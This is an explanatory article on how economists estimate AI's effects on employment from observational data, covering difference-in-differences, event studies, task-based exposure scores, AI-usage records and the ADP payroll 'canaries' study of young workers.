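# Estimating AI's effects on society from observational data

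## What a causal claim about AI's effects needs

Research on how artificial intelligence (AI) affects jobs, pay and the organisation of firms grew quickly after November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT and generative AI, software that produces text, code and images on request, began to spread through offices. The cleanest way to measure these effects would be to give AI to a randomly chosen half of a country's firms, keep it from the rest, and compare the two groups some years later, but nobody can run that experiment. In small trials, some workers get an AI tool and others do not, but a gain in speed on a task does not show whether the employer will later hire fewer people, or hire more because its output is cheaper and it can sell more. Economists therefore rely on observational data, which are records of what firms and workers did when no researcher controlled who got AI.

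Observational data can easily show that two things happened together. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that US hiring of entry-level workers into the occupations most exposed to AI fell markedly around 2022. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, began raising interest rates in March of that year, and ChatGPT came out in November. Anyone who attributes the fall to AI has to work out how much of it would have happened without AI, and there are no records of that.

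### The counterfactual

The causal effect of AI on a call centre's headcount is the difference between its headcount with AI and what its headcount would have been on the same date without AI. Economists write the outcome with AI as Yᵢₜ(1) and the outcome without it as Yᵢₜ(0), where i is the unit (a person, a firm, an occupation) and t is the date. The effect is Yᵢₜ(1) − Yᵢₜ(0). If a centre adopted AI in 2024, only its headcount with AI can be observed in 2026. Its 2026 headcount without AI, called the counterfactual, never existed, so even a larger dataset would not contain it.

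Researchers therefore estimate an average effect instead of the effect on a single unit, E[Yᵢₜ(1) − Yᵢₜ(0) | Dᵢ = 1]. E stands for the average, and Dᵢ equals 1 for the units that AI reached, which economists call "treated", and 0 for the others. Researchers can observe the treated units' outcomes with AI, but they have to estimate what those outcomes would have been without it. They could use the centre's own past if nothing except AI had changed since, or centres without AI if those were otherwise just like the adopters. Neither condition is believable here, because the years after 2022 also brought more expensive credit and the aftermath of a pandemic, and the occupations that AI can do differ from the rest in schooling and in how easily people can do them from home.

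### A difference-in-differences with four numbers

Difference-in-differences estimates an effect by subtracting the change in a comparison group from the change in an affected group. The method dates from the 1840s, and Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, describe it as the most common research design for causal effects in the social sciences. In an invented example, a country counts its customer-service agents and care assistants aged 22 to 25. AI can do much of what the agents do but little of what the care assistants do.

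| Young workers, thousands (invented) | Late 2022 | Late 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-service agents | 200 | 190 | −10 |
| Care assistants | 100 | 105 | +5 |

The care assistants gained 5,000 jobs, so the method involves assuming that the agents would also have gained 5,000 without AI, reaching 205,000. They actually stood at 190,000. In thousands, the estimate is −10 − 5 = −15, a loss of 15,000 jobs. This includes 10,000 jobs that had existed and 5,000 that, by this estimate, would have been added without AI.

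The estimated loss depends on whether growth is measured in workers or in percentages. The number of care assistants grew by 5,000, or 5%. If the number of agents had also grown by 5%, it would have reached 210,000, and the loss would be 20,000. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, point out that two groups that would have moved in parallel in levels generally would not have done so in logarithms, the scale for proportional growth. Researchers therefore have to justify the scale they choose.

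Weighting raises a similar problem. Baker and colleagues compared adult death rates in US counties before and after some states expanded Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, in 2014. With every county counting equally, deaths per 100,000 adults rose from 419.2 to 428.5 in the expanding states and from 474.0 to 483.1 in the others, an estimated effect of 0.1 when calculated from unrounded rates. With counties weighted by population, the estimate is −2.6. The first figure is for the average county and the second for the average adult. Researchers studying AI face a similar choice between estimating effects for the average firm, which is small, and for the average worker, who often works at a larger firm.

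In practice economists get the estimate from a regression, an equation whose unknown numbers a computer chooses so as to fit the data as closely as it can:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + φₜ + β(Dᵢ × Postₜ) + εᵢₜ

Yᵢₜ is employment in group i at date t. αᵢ is a group fixed effect, a number for each group that accounts for everything about it that stays the same at both dates. φₜ is a time fixed effect, a number for each date that accounts for whatever affected both groups alike, such as a recession. Dᵢ is 1 for the agents and 0 for the care assistants. Postₜ is 1 in late 2025 and 0 in late 2022, so the product Dᵢ × Postₜ is 1 in only one of the four cells, the agents after AI. Its coefficient β is the estimated effect, and εᵢₜ is whatever the other terms leave unexplained. With the four invented counts, αᵢ is 200 for the agents and 100 for the assistants, φₜ is 0 and then 5, and β is −15. Employment for the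 agents in 2025 is therefore 200 + 5 − 15 = 190, and εᵢₜ is 0. With thousands of firms in each cell, the fit is no longer exact, and researchers use the scatter in εᵢₜ to judge how far chance alone could have moved β.

Fixed effects can be much finer than this. *AI and Labor Markets* (Chandar, 2025) describes controlling for each firm at each date, which compares jobs within the same firm and removes the effect of a bad year for the whole firm. No fixed effect of this sort removes a cause that changes over time and affects the exposed jobs in particular. Such a cause is a confounder, meaning that it moves with AI exposure or adoption and also affects the outcome, so β includes its effect.

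The simple equation can also give the wrong answer when firms adopt AI at different dates. Suppose one firm adopts in 2024 and loses five jobs to AI that year and eight more in 2025, while a second firm adopts in 2025 and loses five. If the regression uses the early adopter as the comparison for the late one in 2025, the estimated effect is −5 − (−8) = +3, a gain of three jobs, even though both firms lost jobs to AI. Econometricians call such comparisons "forbidden". Roth and colleagues recommend newer estimators that compare each adopter only with firms that have not yet adopted and then average the results.

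### Three assumptions behind the estimate

The figure of −15 is the effect of AI only under three assumptions, and parallel trends is the one that economists argue about most. It holds that both groups would have changed alike had AI not arrived:

E[Yᵢ,₂₀₂₅(0) − Yᵢ,₂₀₂₂(0) | Dᵢ = 1] = E[Yᵢ,₂₀₂₅(0) − Yᵢ,₂₀₂₂(0) | Dᵢ = 0]

The groups may start from different levels, so it doesn't matter that there were twice as many agents as care assistants. But no data can prove the equation true, because its left-hand side contains the agents' employment in 2025 without AI, which nobody can observe. In a randomised trial, random assignment makes the groups comparable on average. With observational data, as Baker and colleagues stress, the people who decide on a treatment may have reasons that bear on the outcome. If a manager buys AI because she expects a weak year, for example, parallel trends would not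 have held even without the software.

The second assumption, which economists call no anticipation, is that the treatment has no effect before it starts. Suppose call centres had already frozen hiring in 2022 because they expected AI, and would otherwise have employed 206,000 young agents that year. Without AI, the number in 2025 would then have been 211,000, and the true loss would be 21,000. The estimate would still be 15,000, because the 2022 baseline already includes part of the effect.

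Third, one unit's treatment must not affect another unit. Suppose care work would not have grown without AI, and its 5,000 extra workers are young people who could not find work in call centres. The number of agents would have stayed at 200,000 without AI, so AI reduced it by 10,000 and reduced employment in the country as a whole by 5,000. The method still gives a loss of 15,000, because it counts the same 5,000 people once as missing agents and again as growth that the agents should have matched. It measures a relative effect, how much worse one group did than another, which may be far from the change in the total.

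### Event studies and pre-trends

With more than two dates, researchers can run an event study, which is a difference-in-differences estimated separately for each period before and after the event. The regression then has one coefficient βₖ for every date k except the last one before the event, which serves as the baseline:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + φₜ + Σₖ βₖ(Dᵢ × 1[t = k]) + εᵢₜ

The indicator 1[t = k] equals 1 at date k and 0 otherwise. The coefficients after the event, plotted in order, show how the effect builds up. The coefficients before the event should be near zero, because AI cannot have had an effect before it arrived. If they are not, the groups were already diverging, which economists call a pre-trend.

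In an earlier count, from late 2019, the invented country had 210,000 young agents and 95,000 young care assistants. Over the next three years, before ChatGPT existed, the agents lost 10,000 jobs and the assistants gained 5,000. If both trends continued and AI had no effect, there would be 190,000 agents and 105,000 assistants in late 2025, the same numbers as in the table. The four numbers would still give an estimate of −15. The event study reveals the error because its coefficients are +15 in 2019, 0 in 2022 and −15 in 2025, which form a straight line whose slope doesn't change when AI arrives.

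A steady gap between the groups before the event is reassuring, but it does not prove that the gap would have stayed steady without the event. Roth and colleagues repeat an example about height. Boys and girls grow in parallel until about 13 and then diverge, so a comparison of their heights before and after that age could wrongly suggest that bar mitzvahs make boys taller. A more common problem is that noise in the data hides differences in trends that already exist. In simulations that Roth based on papers in three leading economics journals, differences that the usual test would detect only half the time often produced a bias as large as the effect the paper had estimated.

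It is better to ask how large a departure from parallel trends would overturn the result. In the Medicaid study, none of the estimates before 2014 differed significantly from zero, yet they averaged about 2.3 deaths per 100,000, larger in absolute size than all but one of the later estimates. Baker and colleagues allowed the departure in 2014 to be as large as the largest earlier one, about 4. The effect of −2.6 then became a range from −6.6 to +1.4, or from −11.1 to +5.1 with sampling error included. The same allowance widens the invented estimate of −15 to a range from −30 to 0. The problem is worse in longer studies, because parallel trends has to hold until the last date. A study of AI from late 2022 to mid-2026 assumes it for three and a half years.

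### Sources of data

All of this requires counts by occupation, age and date. Four kinds of source supply them.

| Source | Coverage | Speed | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household survey (US Current Population Survey) | A sample of 60,000 eligible households from the whole country | Monthly, out within weeks | Age, occupation, job search; thin for small groups |
| Private payroll records (ADP, a US payroll company) | 3.5 to 5 million employees a month in the main research sample, all at client firms | About two months | Age, job title, recorded pay, hires and departures |
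| Register data (Denmark) | Everyone in the country | Slower; a study released in September 2025 ran through 2024 | Employer and pay; AI use only if researchers add a survey |
| Online professional profiles (Revelio Labs, a data company) | People who post a profile | Fast, though people update late | Job titles, seniority, career histories |

The household survey is the only one of these US sources that aims to represent the whole country, but a shrinking share of the households it samples respond. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Report to the Appropriations Committees on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026), response rates have dropped from the low 90s to the upper 60s in percentage terms over 15 years, and one respondent now represents about 3,500 people. At that rate, the invented country's 200,000 young agents would appear as fewer than 60 respondents, and a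 5% fall in their number would appear as a loss of about three.

Payroll records provide large samples but introduce selection problems. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) finds that its sample of ADP records overrepresents large firms, manufacturers, wholesalers and AI-exposed occupations relative to the country, and underrepresents shops and restaurants. Job titles are missing for roughly 30% of the sample, and the researchers fill some of the gaps from the same worker's other months. Their main sample keeps only firms present in every month from January 2021 to June 2026. This excludes firms that opened or closed during that period, so if AI works partly by helping start-ups or putting weak firms out of business, the sample misses those effects.

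Registers have no such gaps, but they do not record whether people use AI, so Humlum and Vestergaard had to match Danish registers with a survey of workers. Online profiles and job advertisements have a subtler weakness. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that AI can change what people post. Employers who can produce an advertisement in seconds may advertise jobs they hardly intend to fill, and AI would then change the number of advertisements even if it had no effect on hiring. Brookings, the Washington think tank, warns more generally of "streetlamp bias", the tendency to study questions for which data happen to exist.

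### Four choices in every study

Before estimating an effect, a researcher has to decide who counts as treated, when treatment began, whom to compare them with, and which outcome to measure. Disagreement in this field comes more from different answers to these questions than from the calculations.

Some researchers count an occupation as treated if it has a high exposure score, which rates how far AI could do or assist its tasks, whether or not anyone in the occupation uses AI. Others define treatment as adoption, meaning actual use. But Chandar asks whether adoption means one use or daily use, use by 1% of staff or 10%, and use of the free version or a subscription. In SIEPR's comparison of sources, the share of US firms using AI is about 20% in the Census Bureau's survey and above 50% among clients of Ramp, an expense-management company whose customers lean towards technology. When researchers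 count AI users as non-adopters, the comparison group includes some of AI's effect, which usually makes the estimate smaller.

Most people use November 2022 as the starting date. SIEPR notes that models could do little at that time and finds a direct effect on hiring more plausible from 2024. An early date makes it harder to separate AI's effects from those of rising interest rates, while a late date risks counting AI's first effects as part of the baseline. Studies of single firms can use the month each firm adopted AI. But firms choose when to adopt, so some economists look for an instrument, something that affects the outcome only by shifting adoption.

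No technique removes the trade-off between choosing a comparison group that resembles the workers being studied and choosing one that AI doesn't affect. Older agents in a call centre face the same business conditions as the younger ones, but AI affects them too, and they may take over the younger agents' work. Care assistants in another town are unlikely to be affected by AI, but the differences that protect them also leave little reason to think their numbers would have changed in the same way as the agents' without AI.

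The estimated effect can depend on which outcome is measured. SIEPR reports that since 2022 the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of US workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth, a difference-in-differences of −0.08 points, slightly in the exposed workers' favour. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure the number of 22-to-25-year-olds employed in exposed occupations and find a large relative decline. Both findings can be right, because young workers are a small part of any occupation and the household survey classifies unemployed people by their last job. A graduate who never gets a first job as a programmer is therefore not counted as an unemployed programmer.

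The outcome could also be something other than work, such as human influence. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) tracks employment month by month so that society can shape the change while it is happening, and its *Canaries Dashboard* uses particular groups of workers as a leading indicator for the wider economy. Some people want a similar indicator for human influence because they worry about gradual disempowerment, the thesis that humans could lose influence over the economy, state and culture step by step as AI replaces their participation. Employers and governments listen to people partly because they need people's work and taxes, and a decline in that need might show in payrolls and public accounts well before it showed in politics. If the loss of influence could become irreversible, a warning would need to come while people still have the power to act on it.

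## Measuring exposure to AI and use of it

Payroll records and household surveys show what job someone holds, but rarely whether that person uses AI. Most studies of employment therefore sort occupations by a score for exposure to AI, while others sort workers or firms by whether they have adopted it. Either way, errors in the sorting carry over into the estimate of AI's effects.

### Building a score from tasks

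In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) built an exposure score that several later scores draw on. They started from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists 19,265 tasks across 1,016 occupations. Raters judged whether a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time a person needs for a task without lowering the quality of the result. They labelled a task E1 if the model could do this by itself, E2 if it would need extra software around it, and E0 if it could not do so either way. In the most widely used version, an E1 task scores 1, an E2 task 0.5 and an E0 task 0. An occupation's score is the weighted average of its task scores, with tasks that O*NET lists as core counting twice as much as supplemental ones.

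| Task of a customer-service agent (invented) | Weight | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer written questions | 2 (core) | E1 | 1 |
| Check an account and issue a refund | 2 (core) | E2 | 0.5 |
| Calm an angry caller | 2 (core) | E0 | 0 |
| Write up the call | 1 (supplemental) | E1 | 1 |
| Show a new colleague round the office | 1 (supplemental) | E0 | 0 |

The weights add up to 8, so the agent's exposure is (2 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 0) ÷ 8 = 0.5. It would be 0.375 if E2 tasks scored 0 instead of 0.5, and 0.625 if they scored 1. This choice matters much more in the real data. By the human ratings, 3% of US workers have more than half of their tasks exposed to the model alone, and up to 49% have half or more exposed when the extra software is included. Most of that difference depends on a guess made in 2023 about software that firms had not yet built.

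The researchers and people who had reviewed model output for OpenAI rated the tasks, as did GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. GPT-4 and the humans agreed 81% of the time on whether a task is E1, but each marked only about 15% of tasks as E1, and two raters who did so at random would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between GPT-4's ratings and the humans' was only 0.22. It was 0.59 for the measure that gives E2 tasks half weight, and agreement improves further when task ratings are averaged over a whole occupation. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their human raters came from a narrow range of occupations. They also found some odd results, such as fairly high exposure for barbers, which they attribute to ignoring how important each task is to the job. A high score doesn't show whether AI makes a worker more valuable or unnecessary.

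To use the score, a researcher has to match O*NET's occupations to the job codes in the employment data. The US household survey has its own codes, and one of them may cover several O*NET occupations. If one code covered both customer-service agents, who score 0.5, and hotel receptionists, who score 0.3, researchers would usually give everyone under it the average, 0.4. Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) tried both this averaging and a more elaborate method that goes back through individual tasks in *AI and Jobs*, a study for the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank. They kept the simple average because it came closer to a benchmark they could check.

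Averages of this kind also hide differences between people with the same job title. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with an index that applies the same kind of rating to tasks that individual workers reported in an international skills survey. Two accountants can then have different scores if one spends the day on spreadsheets and the other with clients.

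### Scores from benchmarks and patents

Eckhardt and Goldschlag describe how Felten, Raj and Seamans instead began with areas in which AI had made measurable progress, such as language modelling. They asked about 2,000 online gig workers how closely each area relates to each human ability in O*NET. An occupation's score depends on how much it relies on the related abilities. The Swedish DAIOE index tracks exposure over time using AI systems' results on benchmarks, or standard tests, in nine areas. *Benchmarking the Future of Work* similarly links benchmark results to 52 human abilities and then to occupations. With such scores, measured exposure can rise each year as models improve, instead of starting all at once in November 2022. The weakness is that a model can do well on a test long before it is reliable enough for office work.

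Eckhardt and Goldschlag ran the same analyses with five exposure scores to see whether the choice of score changes the results. They used the Felten score, the human and GPT-4 versions of the Eloundou score, a score by Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang based on GPT-3.5's ratings of tasks, and one by Webb that measures how much the wording of AI patents overlaps with that of job descriptions. With the Felten score, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers between 2022 and early 2025, and by 0.94 points among the least exposed fifth. The unemployment results were similar across the five scores, as were those for leaving the labour force and changing occupation.

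Unemployment was the exception. From 2022–23 to 2024–25, unemployment in the most exposed fifth rose relative to everyone else's by about 0.2 points with the GPT-4 version of the Eloundou score and about 0.3 with the Eisfeldt score. The other three scores showed no detectable difference. The human and GPT-4 versions of the Eloundou score use the same rubric and tasks, so the finding depended on who did the rating, although chance could explain a gap this small. A language model rated the tasks for both scores that showed a rise. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* lists a chatbot's ability to judge its own capabilities among the assumptions behind such scores.

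The agreement among the five scores is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all rate much the same office occupations highly and Eckhardt and Goldschlag matched them all to the same household survey. People in those occupations have more schooling and higher pay than other workers. If that alone protected them from unemployment, the protection would appear under every score.

### The Anthropic Economic Index

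Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, can see what people ask Claude to do. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) used Claude to match a million conversations from December 2024 and January 2025 to O*NET tasks. Tasks from computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 37.2% of the conversations. About 36% of occupations showed Claude use in at least a quarter of their tasks, and only 4% in at least three quarters. The paper became the first report in a series called the Anthropic Economic Index.

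Handa and colleagues also sorted conversations by how people worked with Claude. They counted a conversation as automation if the user handed over a whole task, or only passed error messages back until the code ran. They counted it as augmentation if the user refined a draft with Claude, learned something from it or had it check finished work. They classified 43% of conversations as automation and 57% as augmentation. These labels describe how people used Claude, not the effect on employment. Someone who refines drafts with Claude may still do the work of two people.

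The split has since moved in both directions. In Anthropic's (2026) later figures, automation accounted for 41% of conversations on the Claude.ai website in January 2025, about 49% in August and 45% in November. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as memory across conversations, may explain part of the fall. The split varies even more by type of customer than by date. Anthropic (2025) found automation in 77% of records from businesses that build Claude into their own software through a programming interface, or API. That share too had dropped sharply by February 2026, according to Anthropic's (2026) report for that month, which also describes coding work moving from the website to the API. The split can therefore change because the product or the mix of customers changes, even if the wider economy uses AI in the same way as before.

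In a report on labour-market impacts, Anthropic combined its usage data with the Eloundou ratings into a measure it calls observed exposure. A task counts only if an LLM could in theory speed it up and people use Claude for it at work often enough. Automated use gets full weight and augmentative use gets half. Anthropic then averaged the task scores, weighting each by the share of working time the task takes. In computer and mathematical occupations, LLMs could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but observed exposure was 33%. Outside those occupations, authorising drug refills is fully exposed under the Eloundou ratings, but Anthropic had not seen Claude do it.

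The Bureau of Labor Statistics also projects slightly less employment growth where observed exposure is higher, with 0.6 points less growth from 2024 to 2034 for every additional 10 points of exposure. The Eloundou score alone shows no such relationship. This agreement between a score and a forecast is little evidence that either is right.

All these figures cover only one company's customers. They omit a translator who uses ChatGPT all day, and may count a person's question to Claude about their diet as dietitians' work. In April 2026 Anthropic began asking users what share of their work AI could do on its own. The answers from about 9,700 respondents were above observed exposure but below the theoretical figure (Anthropic, 2026). However, roughly 30% of the respondents worked in computer and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of US workers.

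Usage data also complicate causal work because changes in employment can affect AI use. If employers in an occupation that is already losing staff use AI to cover the missing workers' tasks, the occupation's usage score will rise because employment fell. A rating of what AI could do, fixed in 2023, at least cannot be affected by employment changes in 2025.

### Five ways to record adoption

Researchers can use several kinds of records to find out which firms or workers use AI, beyond the customers of one developer.

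| Record | What counts as adoption | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Official firm surveys | A manager reports that the firm uses AI | Use that managers don't know about; how many staff use it |
| Worker surveys | A worker reports using AI at work | AI inside other software; often, how much the worker uses it |
| Job advertisements | The advertisement asks for AI skills | Firms that give AI tools to the staff they have |
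| Company spending | The firm pays an AI supplier | Free accounts, subscriptions that staff buy themselves, AI bundled with other software |
| Licences, such as those for Microsoft's Copilot | The employer gives a worker access | Whether the worker uses it; use of other tools |

These records can give very different pictures of the same economy. In mid-2025 about 9% of US firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI, while a survey cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that 46% of US adults who responded had used an LLM at work. The first figure counts firms, so a café has the same weight as a bank, while the second counts people. The Census Bureau also asked specifically about using AI to produce goods or services, which, as Eckhardt and Goldschlag point out, leaves out incidental uses such as summarising a memo.

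In European surveys, question wording alone might make a large difference to the share of workers who report using AI. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) reports that 12% of workers in 35 countries said in 2024 that they used AI at work, when asked a question that named ChatGPT and similar tools. In a telephone survey of EU workers from 2024 and 2025, the figure was 30%, but the question covered any "AI-powered tools" used at least once in the past year. Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish surveys also cover what employers do to encourage or restrict AI.

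### How misclassification shrinks an estimate

Suppose that 10% of the firms recorded as adopters do not in fact use AI, and that 30% of the recorded non-adopters do. Suppose also that AI reduces hiring by 10% at every firm that uses it and that the firms are otherwise alike. Hiring then falls by 9% on average among recorded adopters, because AI affects nine in ten of them, and by 3% among recorded non-adopters. The comparison shows a fall of 6 points, which is 60% of the true effect. In general,

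measured effect = (1 − a − b) × true effect,

where a is the share of recorded adopters who do not use AI and b is the share of recorded non-adopters who do. A researcher who knew both shares could divide the estimate by 0.6 and recover the 10%. In practice b is the harder one to find out, since it consists of use that the record missed.

If hidden use of AI spreads, the measured effect falls further below the true one over time. For example, if the share of recorded users who don't use AI stays at 10%, while the share of recorded non-users who do use it rises from 10% to 30%, the measured effect would fall from 80% of the true effect to 60%. In an event study, a constant harm from AI would then seem to fade.

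The formula also works only if the misrecorded firms are like the rest. Suppose the hidden users were young companies whose hiring, without AI, would have grown 5 points faster than other firms'. Their hiring would then fall by only 5%, and average hiring among recorded non-adopters would fall by 1.5%. The comparison would show a gap of 7.5 points instead of 6. Other differences between the firms could make the comparison overstate the true effect or even give it the wrong sign.

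Henseke found that 1.5% of workers in the fifth of European jobs with the lowest AI exposure scores used AI in 2024, compared with nearly 25% in the highest fifth, a gap of 23.4 points. If AI changed outcomes only for its users, comparing these groups would show 23.4% of the effect on a user, so a 10% effect would appear as 2.3%. This is a rough guide, because AI can also affect people who don't use it, for instance when a firm stops recruiting because its existing staff work faster. But it helps explain why early comparisons by exposure found such small effects.

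### From exposure to adoption in Europe

Henseke's data come from interviews with about 36,600 workers, mostly in the first half of 2024. The share of workers using AI ranged from under 3% in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about 25% in Luxembourg. A one-standard-deviation increase in an occupation's exposure was associated with a 10.1-percentage-point increase in the chance that a worker used AI, or 4.9 points after controls for skills, workplace and industry. The link between exposure and use was stronger among graduates, people whose work involves abstract problems, and employees with a say in how their organisation runs. In the most exposed fifth of occupations, men were 7.5 points more likely to use AI than women in the same occupation.

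Henseke then examined whether adoption was changing the work itself, using workers' reports of whether technology had removed some of their tasks or created new ones. AI users were 13 percentage points more likely than comparable non-users to report lost tasks and 10 percentage points more likely to report new ones. But people whose jobs were already changing may have been more likely to take up AI.

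To deal with this selection into adoption, Henseke kept only workers who use a computer and averaged their answers within 344 cells, each a broad occupation group in one country. Henseke then added occupation and country fixed effects, and finally an instrument for adoption:

instrument = the occupation's exposure × average adoption in the country, leaving out the cell itself.

It predicts extra adoption in exposed occupations in countries that take up AI quickly. The estimates below give the change in the share of workers reporting lost or new tasks when adoption in a cell is 10 points higher.

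| Method | Tasks removed (points) | Tasks created (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | +1.9 | +6.5 |
| Occupation fixed effects | +0.3 | +4.0 |
| Occupation and country fixed effects | +0.3 | +2.1 |
| Instrument, with both fixed effects | −2.5 | +1.0 |
| Same, controlling for home working | −4.8 | −0.1 |

Neither of the basic instrumented estimates differs significantly from zero. But the 95% range for new tasks runs from about −2.2 to +4.2 points, which includes the +2.1 found without the instrument, so the study cannot rule out that AI was creating tasks at a noticeable rate. The range for lost tasks is about −5.1 to +0.1, so if the instrument is valid, any increase was probably very small.

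The instrument's validity is open to doubt, as Henseke acknowledges. Countries that adopt AI quickly may also be digitising office work in other ways, which could change exposed occupations whether or not anyone in them used AI. Controlling for home working weakened the link between the instrument and adoption, which suggests that the instrument partly captures this wider change. Henseke argues that such a confounder would bias the estimates upwards, so the true effects would be smaller still. A version that used growth in firms' AI use, from a separate Eurostat survey, gave similar results.

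Henseke names other limits of the survey. It recorded use only as yes or no, missed AI that workers don't notice, and took place about eighteen months after ChatGPT's release. Its questions about tasks concerned technology in general. It covered only people in work, so it left out those whose whole job had gone. There was also only one round of interviews, so researchers couldn't compare the same job before and after AI arrived.

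## Comparing more and less exposed occupations in payroll data

Employers update payroll records every month, so researchers can use them to compare the same job before and after AI arrived. The best-known study of this kind, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, follows the employees of ADP's client firms by age and by exposure to AI.

### The sample and the groups

ADP runs the payroll for firms that employ more than 26 million people in the US. The researchers use only the records of full-time workers under 70 at firms that appear in the data every month. In the November 2025 version of the study, the sample included 250,000 to 350,000 people aged 22 to 25 each month. The US household survey reaches 44,000 to 51,000 employed people of all ages.

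ADP's researchers assign more than 7,000 standard job titles to official occupation codes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues match each code to the GPT-4 version of the Eloundou exposure score, then sort the occupations into quintiles. The least exposed quintile includes maids, plumbers and home health aides, the middle one includes registered nurses and lorry drivers, and the most exposed includes software developers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also divide workers into six age groups, from 22–25 to 50 and over, and track employment in each combination of age group and exposure quintile relative to November 2022.

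The pattern is visible in individual occupations. By September 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20% below its late-2022 peak, while employment of older developers had grown. Among health aides, employment grew faster for young workers than for older ones.

### How 11% and 10% make 19%

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed quintiles and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers at the start, the exposed occupations had 89 at the end and the others had 110. If the exposed occupations had kept pace, they would have had 110 too. The shortfall is

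1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.19, or 19%.

The 19% decline is relative to employment in the less exposed occupations. For every 100 workers initially employed, the gap of 21 consists of a fall of 11 in the exposed occupations and growth of 10 in the others. The exposed quintiles employed about 57% of workers of this age in November 2022, so their decline lowered the age group's total employment by 0.57 × 11, or about 6%. Growth in the other quintiles raised it by 0.43 × 10, or about 4%. Total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the sample therefore fell by about 2%.

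The 19% estimate may also count some young people twice, as the invented comparison with care assistants did. If the less exposed occupations grew only because they hired people who could not find jobs in the more exposed ones, the shortfall would be 11%.

The gap is barely visible in the whole sample because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of it. Across all ages, employment grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed quintile. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that AI has not caused widespread job losses across the economy.

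### The gap at other ages

The researchers compared age groups by calculating the percentage change in employment for each of more than 600 occupations and estimating how much it differed between exposure quintiles. They used firms present in the data since January 2018, which covers more of the years before ChatGPT. The table shows employment growth in the most exposed quintile minus growth in the least exposed quintile, without controls. The ranges are calculated from the published standard errors.

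| Age | Difference in growth (points) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 | −25.0 to −10.8 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | −11.3 to +1.7 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | −7.3 to +4.5 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 | −6.0 to +6.2 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 | −3.2 to +9.4 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | −6.6 to +4.8 |

A slump in demand for everything that exposed occupations produce should reduce employment of 45-year-olds as well as 23-year-olds, but the older groups show no such decline. The effect may not stop sharply at 25, however. In the larger sample of firms present since 2021, the difference for workers aged 26 to 30 is −7.4 points and statistically significant.

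The result also appears outside the technology industry. In that larger sample, the difference for the youngest group is −19.3 points, compared with −19.0 without computer occupations and −16.6 without technology firms. With five other exposure scores, employment of the youngest workers in the most exposed quintile still fell by 10% to 13%.

### Comparing jobs inside the same firm

Exposed young workers may be concentrated in firms that had a bad few years for other reasons. To deal with this, the researchers also estimated a regression within firms, separately for each age group:

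log E[y_fqt] = α_fq + β_ft + γ_qt

Here y_fqt is the number of workers that firm f employs in quintile q in month t. The firm-by-quintile effect α_fq accounts for the firm's usual mix of jobs, such as a bank's large number of analysts. The firm-by-month effect β_ft absorbs anything that changes employment in all of a firm's quintiles by the same proportion in a given month, such as a lost contract or a hiring freeze. The estimate of interest is γ_qt, the change in a quintile's employment since November 2022 relative to the least exposed quintile in the same firm. The researchers fit the equation as a Poisson regression, a method for counts, because many firms have no young workers in some quintiles and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

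Suppose a firm employs 100 young programmers and 100 young warehouse workers. If it loses a big customer and cuts both groups to 80, β accounts for the whole fall and γ is zero. If it instead cuts the programmers to 70 and the warehouse workers to 80, γ is log(70 ÷ 80) = −0.13, or −13 log points. For small changes, a log point is about 1%.

Firm-by-month effects can remove job losses that AI caused. If a translation agency loses customers to AI and then lays off translators and cleaners in equal proportion, β absorbs those losses too.

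### From 13% to 19%

The study's headline figure has risen in each version, but the latest one measures something different.

| Version | Data up to | Headline measure | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | Within-firm regression | 13% |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | Within-firm regression | 16% |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | Simple gap | 19% |

The simple gap, calculated as above, was 15% with data up to July 2025, so the shortfall grew from 15% to 19% when measured consistently. The first two figures also look slightly high as shortfalls. The November 2025 version reports a coefficient of −15 log points, which means that exposed employment was 14% below the comparison level or, equivalently, that the comparison level was 16% above exposed employment.

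Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they now emphasise the simple gap because it requires no modelling choices. But the gap still requires choosing which quintiles to group together, and it includes the firm-level shocks that the regression was meant to remove. The within-firm results had also become less stable, as the coefficients for workers aged 22 to 25 show. The p-value in brackets is the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if there were no true difference.

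| Release and sample rule | Most exposed quintile (log points) | Second most exposed (log points) |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025, strict | −11.7 (p = 0.02) | −10.5 (p = 0.02) |
| August 2026, strict | −5.3 (p = 0.26) | −12.8 (p = 0.02) |
| August 2026, minimal | −6.8 (p = 0.03) | −11.3 (p = 0.003) |

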